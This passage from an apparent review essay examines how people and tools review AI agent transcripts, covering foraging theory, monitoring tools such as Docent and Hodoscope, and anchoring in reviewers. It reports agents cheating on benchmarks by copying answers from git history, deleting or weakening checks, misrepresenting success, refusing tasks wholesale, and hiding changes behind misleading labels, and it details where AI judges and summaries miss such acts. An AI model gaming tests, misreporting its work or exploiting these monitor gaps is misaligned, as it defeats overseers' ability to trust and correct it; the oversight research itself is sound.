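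A better measure of a finding's value is whether it could change a decision. Bryant gives Pirolli's example of a shopper who visits a price-comparison site. The visit is worth the money saved minus the cost of looking. By that standard, a tenth example of an agent's untidy code is worth nothing to a reviewer who would accept the work anyway. Bryant adds that intelligence analysis has no comparable monetary measure and that the analyst's goals change during the work. Both problems also apply to reviewing an agent's work.

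### Why unflagged transcripts go unread

A reviewer also has to choose which transcripts to open at all. Foraging theory treats this as an animal's choice of diet. The reviewer ranks types of item by profitability, which is the value of an item divided by the time it takes to handle, and starts with the best type. The next type is worth adding only if its profitability beats the overall rate from the better types alone. With λ for the number of items of a type that turn up per minute of searching, g for the value of each and t for its handling time, the rate for a given diet is

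R = Σλg / (1 + Σλt)

where the sums run over the types in the diet.

Bryant repeats an example of Pirolli's about a woman who runs a business by email. An order earns her $10, and one spam message in a hundred saves her $10, so a spam message is worth ten cents on average. Each message takes a minute to read. When orders arrive every four hours, orders alone bring in about 4 cents a minute, so she should read the spam as well. When they arrive every hour, they bring in about 16 cents a minute, and she should ignore it. The amount of spam doesn't change either answer.

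The same rule can keep reviewers from ever opening unflagged transcripts, which is a problem for oversight because some of those are bad. Of the 10,000 transcripts in the earlier example, 857 were flagged and 65 of those were bad, while 35 of the 9,143 unflagged ones were bad. Suppose each takes five minutes to read, and reading always reveals whether the run was bad. The reviewer then finds one bad run for every 66 minutes spent on flagged transcripts, and one for every 22 hours spent on unflagged ones. Under the rule, unflagged transcripts are worth opening only if each new flagged one takes more than about 94 minutes to arrive. With 857 flagged transcripts already in the queue, the reviewer has 71 hours of reading to do first. If new flags arrive faster than people can clear them, a reviewer following the rule will never open an unflagged transcript, however many there are.

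This policy of skipping unflagged transcripts is the right one for catching as many bad runs as possible in a week, but the team learns nothing from it about what its detector misses. The diet model assumes the reviewer already knows what each type of item is worth. If a new AI model misbehaves in a way the detector doesn't flag, unflagged transcripts become more valuable, and a reviewer who never opens any can't find that out.

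At the rate in the example, a reviewer would have to read about 181 unflagged transcripts, which takes 15 hours, to have an even chance of finding a bad one. Similarly, Eliassen (2009) points out that when animals sample patches to learn what they contain, the sampling takes time and can mean leaving a good patch too early, yet foraging models seldom account for either effect. A team that wants to know its miss rate therefore has to set aside time for reading unflagged transcripts, since doing so will never be worthwhile just as a way to find bad runs.

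### Guessing what lies behind a label

People rarely know what an item contains before they open it, so they guess from cues such as titles and snippets. These cues are called information scent. In the Ariane documents, the titles were often misleading.

Pirolli's model of scent adds up the evidence from each cue. Bryant gives the formula as

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

Here A_i measures how strongly the cues bring to mind the thing the person is looking for, B_i is how strongly it comes to mind before any cues, S_ji is how closely cue j is associated with it, and W_j is the attention paid to that cue. In the lecture slides *Information foraging, interface design, and human factors*, Kang and Cui explain the statistical interpretation, in which B_i is the logarithm of the prior odds that the thing is there and each cue adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

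For example, suppose one step in 100 contains the evidence a reviewer wants, and the word "skip" is ten times as common in the labels of those steps as in other labels. Seeing "skip" in a label raises the odds that the step contains the evidence from 1:99 to about 1:10. A second word that is just as informative would make the odds roughly even.

Adding the cues together is valid only if they are independent. Two words in a label written by the agent are not independent, because both reflect the agent's description of what it did. If the agent deletes a check and labels the step "cleaned up tests", the label gives the reviewer no cue that points to the deletion. Labels that software derives from the change itself, such as "removed 1 check", would be harder for the agent to distort.

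### Do people search this way?

Some early tests suggest that people search roughly as the mathematical models predict. Kang and Cui describe an experiment in which twelve adults from Xerox and Stanford used Scatter/Gather to collect articles on topics of varying difficulty. The hard topics had 46 relevant articles on average, the medium ones 303 and the easy ones 865. The diet model predicted that people would pick one cluster for hard and medium topics and two for easy ones. They picked 1.38, 1.63 and 2.25 on average, so they did pick more clusters for easy topics, but slightly more than predicted at every level of difficulty. In a separate test that Bryant recounts, a computer model based on scent did well at predicting which web links people clicked and when they left a site, though the detailed records came from only four people working on two tasks.

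How people decide when to stop searching is more worrying for oversight. Bryant describes experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which people divided their time between two tasks. In the rule that best fitted their behaviour, persistence with a task declines steadily but rises a little after each success. A reviewer who behaves like this will linger over a transcript with several small problems near the top and abandon one that starts cleanly. Duggan and Payne also found that people who skim a text leave a section once it stops being informative enough. This works only if the beginning of a section indicates how useful the rest is, so it would fail with an agent that behaves well for three hours and then disables a check.

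The marginal value theorem has a related limitation. Zalabak (2026) notes that its threshold is a running tally of past rewards and involves no planning towards the alternatives. If a reviewer knows that the next run in the queue had access to customers' data, that is a reason to move on, but a threshold based only on earlier transcripts would not reflect it.

The nearest test to agent review is a study of programmers looking for bugs. *How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, 2013) gave ten professional programmers at IBM two real, unsolved bug reports for a newsreader with about 80,000 lines of code. One report described a broken feature and the other a missing one. The programmers had up to an hour for each and thought aloud. They made about four times as many remarks about following scent as about hypotheses, and this held for every programmer on both bugs.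 Sometimes they stated only one or two new hypotheses per bug. People may form hypotheses without mentioning them, so the ratio probably exaggerates the difference. Still, it agrees with Sieck and colleagues' finding that even experts seldom compare explanations aloud.

Lawrance and colleagues then tried to predict which piece of code each programmer would open next. Their model compares the words near each link with the words of the bug report, then spreads the scores along the links between pieces of code. For the broken feature, the top fifth of the model's list included the programmer's next stop about 90% of the time, and the model did better than a simpler method that compared the bug report with the code at the destination. For the missing feature, the simpler method did better. With one success and one failure, the study gives only weak support to the idea that nearby cues guide people's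 search.

A firmer result is that the text of the bug report predicted the programmers' movements better than their own remarks about what they were looking for. This is partly because remarks such as "Where is that?" contain little information a computer can use. But a flag serves roughly the same purpose for a reviewer as a bug report does for a programmer, so its wording may well influence where the reviewer looks. A flag that reads "Possible test tampering" would send reviewers to the test files, even if the serious problem was in a script that publishes the software.

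Developers also misjudge where links will take them. Henley (2021), in *A theory of how developers seek information*, explains that the best choice has the highest ratio of value to effort, but people have to choose by the ratio they expect. Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally*, found that more than half of the places developers chose to visit were less useful than they had expected, and almost four in ten took more effort to reach or read.

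This could happen even if developers' guesses were right on average, because the link that looked best would often be one they had overrated, so choosing it would tend to disappoint. Some of the disappointing links may still have been the best ones available. Either way, the labels gave people too little information. Showing the changed lines beside the label would let a reviewer see that a step is uninteresting without opening it.

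People also search differently depending on what they have to produce. In *To Fix or to Learn?*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2015) gave eleven computer science students the same bug. Six had to fix it, and five had to learn enough to help someone else fix it. The two groups did not differ significantly in their information goals, but they did in where they chose what to open next (p = 0.002, from 81 decisions). Those who had to explain the bug relied more on overviews such as file lists and search results. The finding is tentative because the study was so small, but it suggests that a reviewer who has to explain what an agent did may see more of the run than one who only has to accept or reject it.

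Two further studies of programmers are relevant to what the interface should let reviewers do for themselves. *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2013) found that nine professional developers spent half their time foraging. They relied more than the researchers expected on enrichment, the theory's term for changing the surroundings to make the search easier, for instance by running a query that gathers scattered results into one list. *An empirical evaluation of models of programmer navigation* (Singh, Henley and colleagues, 2017) compared several ways of predicting a programmer's next move, and the most accurate was based on how recently the programmer had visited each place. If reviewers return to recent places as often as programmers do, a search tool that erases the record of what they have opened, as the one in the Ariane study did,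 makes one of their most common moves harder.

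## Tools that choose which transcripts people read

A reviewer with thousands of transcripts usually opens only the few that software selects. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI reviewers to help look for cheating because it had tested too many models for its staff to feasibly search every transcript, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*.

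Tools that choose which transcripts people read mostly work in one of two ways. In search by description, the reviewer describes a behaviour they already suspect, and a model looks for it. In search by difference, the software finds what one group of runs does more often than other groups, and the reviewer decides whether it matters. This second method can turn up a problem that nobody has thought of.

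### Describing the behaviour

Docent, the software Schwettmann described, turns a vague description into a rubric. Transluce released it in March 2025. In the original version, a model applied the rubric to every transcript, and the software clustered the results and linked each one to the passages it cited. In an early demonstration, Transluce used Docent to find software packages missing from a set of test tasks. Adding them raised the share of tasks GPT-4o solved from 68.6% to 78%.

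Transluce no longer recommends search and clustering as the main way to work, according to a notice in its documentation. Instead, the reviewer asks a coding agent a question, and the agent writes a short program called an Analysis Plan. Some steps of the plan query a database of runs, and others give text to a model to read. For example, a query might select 100 transcripts, and a model might check each one separately for attempts to open files that don't exist. Another query would then gather the 100 answers, and a final model call would group them by cause. In *A framework for verifiable analysis of AI behavior* (2026), Transluce reports using Docent to find cheating on a software engineering benchmark in about 15 minutes.

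Reviewers can now check how the tool interpreted their question by inspecting every step's input, prompt and output, but they may not do so. They can also insist on approving each reading step before it runs, though both sample requests in Transluce's *Docent Agent* include an instruction for the agent to accept its own plan automatically. A mistake in the plan can hide relevant runs from the reviewer. One of the samples covers only failed runs, which suits its question about why a model fails. A reviewer who reused that filter to look for misconduct would never see a run in which the model cheated and passed.

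Turning a description into a usable rubric takes more work than writing the description. Zhang's measure of misrepresented success began with the idea that the agent leaves the user with a more favorable picture of the work than the evidence supports. A model expanded this idea into a procedure for an AI judge, which lists the agent's claims, looks for the evidence behind each one and excludes honest hedges. The researchers tried the rubric on 100 random sessions and checked the cases it marked severe. A different model then argued that the agent was innocent in each severe case. These checks mainly remove false alarms. Only about 2% of sessions had severe cases, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two, far too few to show how many severe cases the judge misses.

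Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs, also lets users describe what they want to find. Its checks, called scanners, either match text patterns or use an AI judge (Meridian Labs, *Inspect Scout*). In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) built a scanner to find runs in which an agent refused a security task. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in too many ways for this to work. They then gave an AI judge four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and required it to explain its answer and cite messages. They note that requiring citations helps because judges sometimes report content that is clearly not in the transcript.

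On 400 hand-labelled samples, the judge's F1 score, which combines the share of refusals it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.998 out of 1. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and one researcher labelled all the samples. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some agents gave up and called the task unsolvable, and it widened the definition of refusal to include them. A judge can therefore apply its rubric almost perfectly even when the rubric leaves out a form of the behaviour.

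### What AISI found in 6,390 transcripts

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a larger study, shows how much the choice of method affects what people find. In the study, nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 security puzzles, which involve finding a hidden string of text. Researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the puzzles and saw that some models refused to take part or gave up.

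They then plotted the lengths of all the transcripts. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, labelled B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in these were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 mostly submitted these apologies as answers, and it used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Anyone who looked only at its success rate would have thought B4 couldn't do tasks that it hadn't tried. Counting messages takes almost no effort, but the researchers knew what the long transcripts might mean because they had read some first.

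AI judges were less helpful with another model, B5. A keyword search found a stock refusal in 10% of its transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. The AI judges, which read transcripts from ten unsolved and ten solved puzzles, found almost nothing wrong with B5. One reason may be that they reported the share of messages with a problem, which is tiny when a long transcript contains a single refusal. They also read only the agent's commentary, and more than three-quarters of B5's commentary messages were empty.

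AISI's judges read one message at a time because they were less reliable when given whole transcripts. That works for finding an apology, but not for finding misconduct that shows only when someone connects distant steps. The judges also did not read the agent's commands, so they would have missed an agent that deleted a check without commenting on it. Testing for one statement in 90 failed transcripts cost about £30, so testing all 6,390 might cost around £2,100. AISI spot-checked the judges' answers but did not measure their error rates.

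UK AISI now uses such scans in emergencies too. After an agent in one of its tests proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project in 2026, the institute reviewed all 122 runs using both automated scanning and expert reading.

### Comparing groups of runs

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) observe in *Hodoscope* that misconduct often varies across models and tasks. One model may exploit a loophole that others don't find, or a model may cheat on one set of tasks and behave well on another. Their tool, also called Hodoscope, looks for such differences in five steps.

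It first splits each run into actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely reason, leaving out file and project names. Another model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. Each list is then reduced to a point on a flat map, where similar actions lie close together.

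The fourth step estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] Σ_{h≠g} f_h(p)

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, and K is the number of groups. Suppose one of four models has a density of 0.30 at some point, and the others have densities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The difference is 0.28, and the map colours the area red. If all four had a density of 0.30, the difference would be zero and the map would show nothing there, however serious the behaviour was.

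The last step puts one group's actions in order for reading. The first is the action with the largest density difference, and each later one has the highest value of

score(i) = w(Δ_g(x_i)) × (distance from action i to the nearest action already chosen)

The weight w rises with the density difference. The distance keeps reviewers from reading twenty near-copies of one action. Reviewers can also ignore the list and explore the map, where clicking a point opens the original action.

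### How soon the first problem appears

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on about 63,000 actions from three sets of coding runs. In Commit0, agents must rewrite code removed from a project. In ImpossibleBench, they can pass the tasks only by cheating. The third set compares a model called iQuest with four others on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed problem, averaged over ten random half-samples of the data.

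| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any weighting by density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Share of actions that are problems | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |

Hodoscope reached the first problem 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. The speedup depends heavily on how common the problem is, because a reviewer who reads at random needs only about six actions to find a problem that makes up 17% of them. On Commit0, no method could have achieved a larger speedup than Hodoscope did.

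Weighting by density mattered most. Without it, the tool spread its choices across the map and did worse than random order on all three sets. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the result without the comparison varied widely between samples. Summaries were crucial for iQuest, but cheaper models could write them about as well.

The test was easier than a real search in some ways. It counted only actions by the group known to contain the problem, but a reviewer of Commit0 would have had 15 models to choose from. The ordering is more useful for discovering that a problem exists than for collecting examples of it. Of the first twenty actions on the list, an average of 1.2 were confirmed problems on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench.

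Using the tool on Commit0, Zhong and colleagues noticed an unusual cluster of cases in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 looked up the original code in the project's history. The benchmark's designers had removed the code but left the history in place, so an agent could find the original and copy it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and it took nearly four times as long per run. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. Every score is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that there were only 16 tasks. In that case, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and the others solved two fewer each. A drop of two could partly be chance.

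*Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, a post about the tool, names Claude Opus as another model that looked up the original code. The cluster still stood out because the comparison was with the average of all the other models, most of which looked up the code less often.

### When the judge calls it routine

A similar problem arose in SWE-bench. In one run, iQuest used the command "git log" to find the official fix in the project's history. Zhong and colleagues showed this action to an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked whether anything was suspicious. The judge called it "a routine investigation step", but recognised the problem at once when told that some agents copy fixes this way. Programmers use the command constantly, so the first answer was reasonable without that information, though this was only one judge and one action.

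A human reviewer could make the same mistake, and the measurements in the table don't account for this. A problem counts as found once a suspicious action reaches the top of the list, even if the reviewer doesn't realise it is suspicious. Nobody has tested whether clusters help, but they may, because forty look-ups by one model seem odder than a single look-up when the other models made hardly any.

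Telling a judge what to look for can also backfire. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to a judge's instructions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught rose from 36% to 44%, but the share that GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, caught fell from 86% to 58%. They suggest the examples may have made the stronger judge look mainly for particular patterns. If so, teams that feed each discovery back into their judges should check that the judges haven't become worse at catching everything else.

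### Choices that the agent did not report

Some of the decisions a reviewer most needs to know about involve no misconduct. An agent might delete saved data while tidying up, or change how a program handles missing values, and never mention it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI judges notice such choices. In the first part, the judge sees a project's documentation with some requirements removed and must identify which behaviour is now unexplained. The second part uses a program with five changes that its tests don't detect. The third uses 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done.

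Eight models attempted the task, first with the raw record and then with a structured view that groups each request with the agent's actions and replies. In real sessions, the models identified at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases with the raw record and 37% to 61% with the structured view. Evidence was harder to find in longer sessions. Three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the raw sessions and 42% on the longest third.

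In a separate test, three models had to decide whether a session contained any choice the user should hear about. Half of the 100 sessions did. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates.

| AI judge | Record | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Structured | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% | 0.3 |
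| Kimi K3 | Structured | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% | 0.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Structured | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna had by far the highest hit rate, but it flagged nearly every session. With the raw record, none of the three models did much better than guessing. The structured view seems to have helped all of them, although with 50 sessions of each kind, each d′ is uncertain by about 0.5 either way.

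Sun and colleagues also checked whether the judges failed because they lacked the evidence. In the real sessions, whenever a judge missed the choice, its input contained the complete evidence. In the other two parts, this was true of roughly 70% to 80% of failures. Better search would therefore fix only a minority of these errors, since the judges mostly had the right passage but failed to identify why it mattered.

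The real sessions have their own bias, because they include only choices that a user noticed and objected to. Reviewers most need a tool for the choices that nobody noticed, and those may be harder to detect.

### Nobody has measured what reviewers gain

None of these studies gave ordinary reviewers the same transcripts with and without the tool. Sun and colleagues tested the structured view on models, although they present it as an aid to human oversight. Zhong and colleagues reviewed the transcripts themselves. Each discovery took them less than ten minutes and at most twelve actions, but they had designed the map, and two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench. A reviewer who has never seen such a map might take far longer or spend time on harmless clusters. Transluce's 15 minutes also came from people who know Docent well.

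There is also little information about what the tools leave out. A rare exception is METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of runs that includes agents gaming their tests. People read 2,690 of the runs and found problem behaviour in 1,676. Another 8,229 runs were labelled harmless without a thorough check, and METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. If all the mislabelled runs contain problem behaviour, there are about 490 more problem runs, over a fifth of the collection's total.

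Any team could make a similar estimate by reading a random sample of what its tool passed over, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. The sample has to be large to be reassuring. If a reviewer reads 100 of the 9,143 unflagged transcripts in the earlier example and finds nothing wrong, as many as 3% of them, or about 270 runs, could still be bad. Reading 300 without finding a problem would lower that limit to about 90, but under the diet model a busy reviewer has no reason to read that many.

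### What summaries and clusters suggest

Software has often described a transcript before a reviewer opens it. In Hodoscope, each summary includes a model's guess at the motive, in a phrase beginning with "For". An edit to a test might appear as "edited a test file / for matching new behaviour". If early information anchors people as Sieck and colleagues propose, a reviewer who reads this line first will start by looking for a routine update.

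Hodoscope also instructs the model not to summarise the output of a successful command. This keeps the map tidy, but it left out the output of "git log", which contained the answer the agent was supposed to work out. The tool still exposed the cheating because the look-ups were so common in one group. A single look-up by one agent would have had an innocent-looking label and no cluster to make it stand out.

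Docent's clusters also depend on earlier summaries. In the example plan, the model that groups the results receives 100 short answers and none of the transcripts. If one of those answers repeats an agent's claim that a test was out of date, the run may be put in a cluster called "updating old tests". Transluce warns that a step can cite only what it received directly, so a citation in the final report may lead to another model's answer rather than the transcript. Reviewers who tend to accept an AI judge's label may not go on to check the transcript itself.

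Clusters also encourage people to judge many runs by a few examples. Zhong and colleagues say that a reviewer needs to examine only a small number of actions from a cluster to characterise it, which is reasonable when the actions are alike. But suppose a cluster labelled "updating old tests" contains 49 harmless runs and one in which the agent weakened a password check. A reviewer who opens three of the 50 runs at random has a 6% chance of seeing the bad one.

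## Experiments on anchoring and the order of evidence

Sieck and colleagues proposed that early information, such as a cluster's label, anchors people. Interviews and small tests can't show how much it changes their judgments, but an experiment can if two groups get the same evidence and differ only in what they see first.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts the best-known demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of UN members are African countries. Those who saw 10 typically answered 25%, and those who saw 65 typically answered 45%. *Studying the resiliency of the anchoring bias to locus of control* (Alves et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which people first say whether the true figure is above or below the random number and then give their best estimate. The anchoring index is the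 gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the two numbers, here 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the number had no influence, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the number did.

Anchoring is the pull of an early piece of information on a later judgment, beyond that information's value as evidence. The number on the wheel had no value as evidence, so the whole 20-point gap was anchoring. A flag from a decent detector does have some, so a reviewer would also be wrong to ignore it. Confirmation bias differs from anchoring because it means seeking or favouring evidence for something one already believes, and nobody had to believe the number on the wheel. Primacy is closer to anchoring. It means giving earlier items in a series more weight than later ones, and it can happen even when every item is relevant.

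### When the first item should count

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the amount by which a first item should move the final judgment. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it turns up in bad runs than in good ones. Then

final odds = starting odds × ratio for the flag × ratio for the transcript, given the flag

In the earlier example, 1% of runs were bad, so the odds that a run is bad start at 1:99. The flag's ratio is its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate, 65%/8% or about 8, so the flag raises the odds to about 1:12. Suppose the reviewer then finds an explanation for the changed test that is ten times as common in good runs as in bad ones. The odds fall to about 1:122, a probability of 0.8%. If the reviewer had found the explanation before seeing the flag, the odds would have fallen to 1:990 and then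 risen to the same 1:122.

The final judgment should therefore be the same in either order. If reviewers who see the flag first end up at 4% on average and those who see it last end up at 0.8%, at least one group has made an error. Another test varies how reliable the first item is. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) gives language models the same number, presented either as the output of a random generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Any shift toward the number when it is presented as random is anchoring, while the extra shift when it is presented as reliable may be justified.

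Two things make the test harder to apply to a real review. First, the flag and the transcript may not be independent. If an AI judge raised the flag because the agent called a test out of date, a reviewer who has read that remark should give the flag extra weight only if the judge may have noticed something else. Second, the first item may change what the reviewer opens next. Two reviewers who start with different items may then see different evidence and each reason correctly from it, so the fault is in how they searched for evidence.

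Departing from Bayes's rule does not always make people less accurate. In *Trust Your Gut*, Koonchanok, Papka and Reda (2024) had people estimate relationships, such as the one between education and income, from graphs with 7, 15 or 30 data points. When the sample was unrepresentative, people were often closer to the truth than Bayesian calculations were, apparently because they distrusted data that looked odd. But the researchers set the "true" relationships by averaging the beliefs of 61 crowd workers, which favours anyone who sticks to common opinion. People were also overconfident. An experiment on reviewers should count wrong verdicts as well as departures from Bayes's rule.

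### A number changed the answer and a video changed the search

Cho, Wesslen and colleagues (2017), in *The Anchoring Effect in Decision-Making with Visual Analytics*, tested whether anchoring still occurs when people have a rich tool and time to use it. They analysed data from 81 people who spent about 25 minutes with a program that finds upcoming events in Twitter posts and shows them on a map and a calendar, among other views. Participants estimated how many protests took place in California over two weeks in November 2016. Some were first asked whether the number was higher or lower than 8, and others whether it was higher or lower than 152. They also watched a three-minute training video that started the investigation from either the map or the calendar.

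People who saw the number 8 estimated 21.1 protests on average, and people who saw 152 estimated 52.7, an anchoring index of 0.22. Unlike the number from the wheel, this one came from a researcher's question, so people may reasonably have taken it as a hint. A suspicion score at the top of a review screen would raise the same problem, because reviewers would be right to give the score some weight if it were at all informative.

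The video affected where people looked but had no detectable effect on their estimates. People who watched the map video spent significantly more time on the map than on the calendar, while those who watched the calendar video showed no clear preference. The number had no such effect on where people looked.

### Training that made people surer

Protest counts had no agreed right answer, so the same group ran a second experiment where they could measure accuracy. In *Anchored in a Data Storm*, Wesslen, Santhanam and colleagues (2018) asked 94 participants, mostly master's students, to judge whether eight anonymised Twitter news accounts were real news outlets or sources of misinformation. The tool showed these eight among 82 accounts, with the known ones already marked. One main view showed who mentioned and retweeted whom, and the other ranked accounts on features of their language, such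 as anger and fairness. Two secondary views showed the tweets and the people and places in them.

Everyone watched a general introductory video. Some then watched a second video, in which someone investigated an example account using one or both of the main views. Most also received two or four written cues, for example that real news accounts tend to rank lower on anger and fear. The researchers ran two rounds of 47 people and randomly assigned people to groups within each round.

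| Round | Second video | Written cues | People | Accuracy | Minutes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 14 | 73.2% | 31.7 | 74.7% |
| 1 | Network, then language | All four | 17 | 70.1% | 26.3 | 81.8% |
| 1 | Language, then network | All four | 16 | 71.9% | 25.5 | 82.2% |
| 2 | None | All four | 15 | 69.2% | 26.4 | 73.8% |
| 2 | Language only | Two on language | 17 | 67.4% | 27.2 | 84.3% |
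| 2 | Network only | Two on the network | 15 | 61.3% | 26.1 | 77–78% |

In the first round, people with the extra training finished five or six minutes sooner and were seven or eight points more confident, but they were no more accurate. The difference in confidence was statistically significant in both rounds, but the difference in time was borderline in the first round and absent in the second. The written cues may account for the time saved, because the group that had only the cues was also fast. The videos seem to account for the confidence, because cues alone did not raise it. Both inferences compare groups from different rounds, two months apart, so they are less reliable than comparisons within a round.

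If the confidence ratings can be read as probabilities, people with no extra training were well calibrated, with confidence only 1.5 points above accuracy. The gap was 10 to 12 points for people who saw both views in the video and about 17 points for those who saw only one. A reviewer trained on a demonstration of one part of a tool might similarly close cases too readily.

*Investigating Effects of Visual Anchors on Decision-Making about Misinformation* (Wesslen, Santhanam and colleagues, 2019) provides weaker evidence about order than its title suggests. The researchers predicted that the view shown first would have more influence, but they found little sign of it. Only two groups received the same training in opposite orders, and they hardly differed in accuracy, time or confidence. People whose training left out the language view were the least accurate, but even that result is uncertain.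 With about 16 people per group and eight judgments each, chance alone could produce a difference of ten points.

Training also made people consider the raw material less important. Those with neither a video nor cues rated the importance of the tweets at 6.1 out of 7, higher than they rated any other view, while every other group rated the tweets at 5.0 or lower. On the hardest account, *Time* magazine's, the cues conflicted, and people who had not watched a second video did better. An agent's run may be similar when the usual warning signs are misleading.

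Wesslen and colleagues also grouped participants by their clicks and timing. Participants in one cluster explored for nearly ten minutes before their first decision, compared with three to seven minutes in the other clusters, and were right 82.8% of the time. They were also the most motivated, so, as with the persistent analysts in the Ariane study, there is no way to tell whether the extra time made them more accurate.

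### Own judgment first, or the AI's verdict first

In a review tool, the first information a reviewer sees is often an AI's verdict, but the designer can delay it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared showing the verdict first with showing it later. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts from the start. The other eight entered provisional answers, then saw the verdicts and could revise their answers.

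| Measure | AI verdict first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Findings called present when the AI flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which people found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two rows that depend on whether the AI was right cover only findings on which experts usually agree. As with rare bad runs, overall accuracy is not very informative here, because only 7% of the findings were present. The groups' sensitivity (d′) was about 2.4 and 2.3, so the order made almost no difference to how well people distinguished present findings from absent ones. The order did affect how much they followed the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

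A red triangle appeared next to the AI's confidence figure whenever that figure reached 60%. The triangle added no information, so a Bayesian reviewer would ignore it. Radiologists who saw the AI first called a finding present 20% of the time when the figure was just below 60% and 48% of the time when it was just above. Among those who answered before seeing the AI, the shares were 25% and 40%. That group rarely changed its answers after seeing the AI, so most of its increase must come from differences in the findings themselves. The larger increase in the AI-first group is probably due to anchoring on the triangle. A flag that appears at a threshold may therefore influence reviewers more than the underlying score justifies.

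For oversight, the most dangerous error is to approve a bad run because the AI judge raised no flag. The order of evidence mattered less for this error. When the AI missed a finding, the AI-first group still caught it 73% of the time and the other group 75%, though there were few such cases and the uncertainty is several points either way. False flags had more influence, leading to wrong diagnoses in 41% of cases in the AI-first group and 36% in the other. Flags also had little influence on findings that need urgent care, perhaps because people examined those more carefully, but that comparison was not part of the original plan.

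Asking people for a provisional answer did not slow them down; both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But once people had committed to an answer, they mostly ignored the AI. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with it. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they saw something the AI had not flagged (6% of such findings, against 11% in the other group), and they rated the tool less useful.

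*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) links this reluctance to confidence. In the study, 27 people gave an answer, rated their confidence on a five-point scale and then saw the AI's prediction. In the 206 cases where they disagreed with the AI, the odds of switching fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence, whether or not the AI was right. An interface that asks for the reviewer's judgment first therefore replaces the early influence of the AI's prediction with that of the reviewer's own first answer.

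Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often the AI is right. In Fogliato and colleagues' results, showing the AI first raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong, so it would help overall if the AI were right more than two-thirds of the time. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, and accuracy counts a missed bad run and a false alarm equally. But the calculation shows why lower agreement with an AI is not an improvement in itself. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the advice was right 75% of the time, people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding at random would have introduced three errors for each one corrected.

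### Making people think before they accept

Asking for a provisional answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgment and makes people reason. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a "time-out" before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing functions with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

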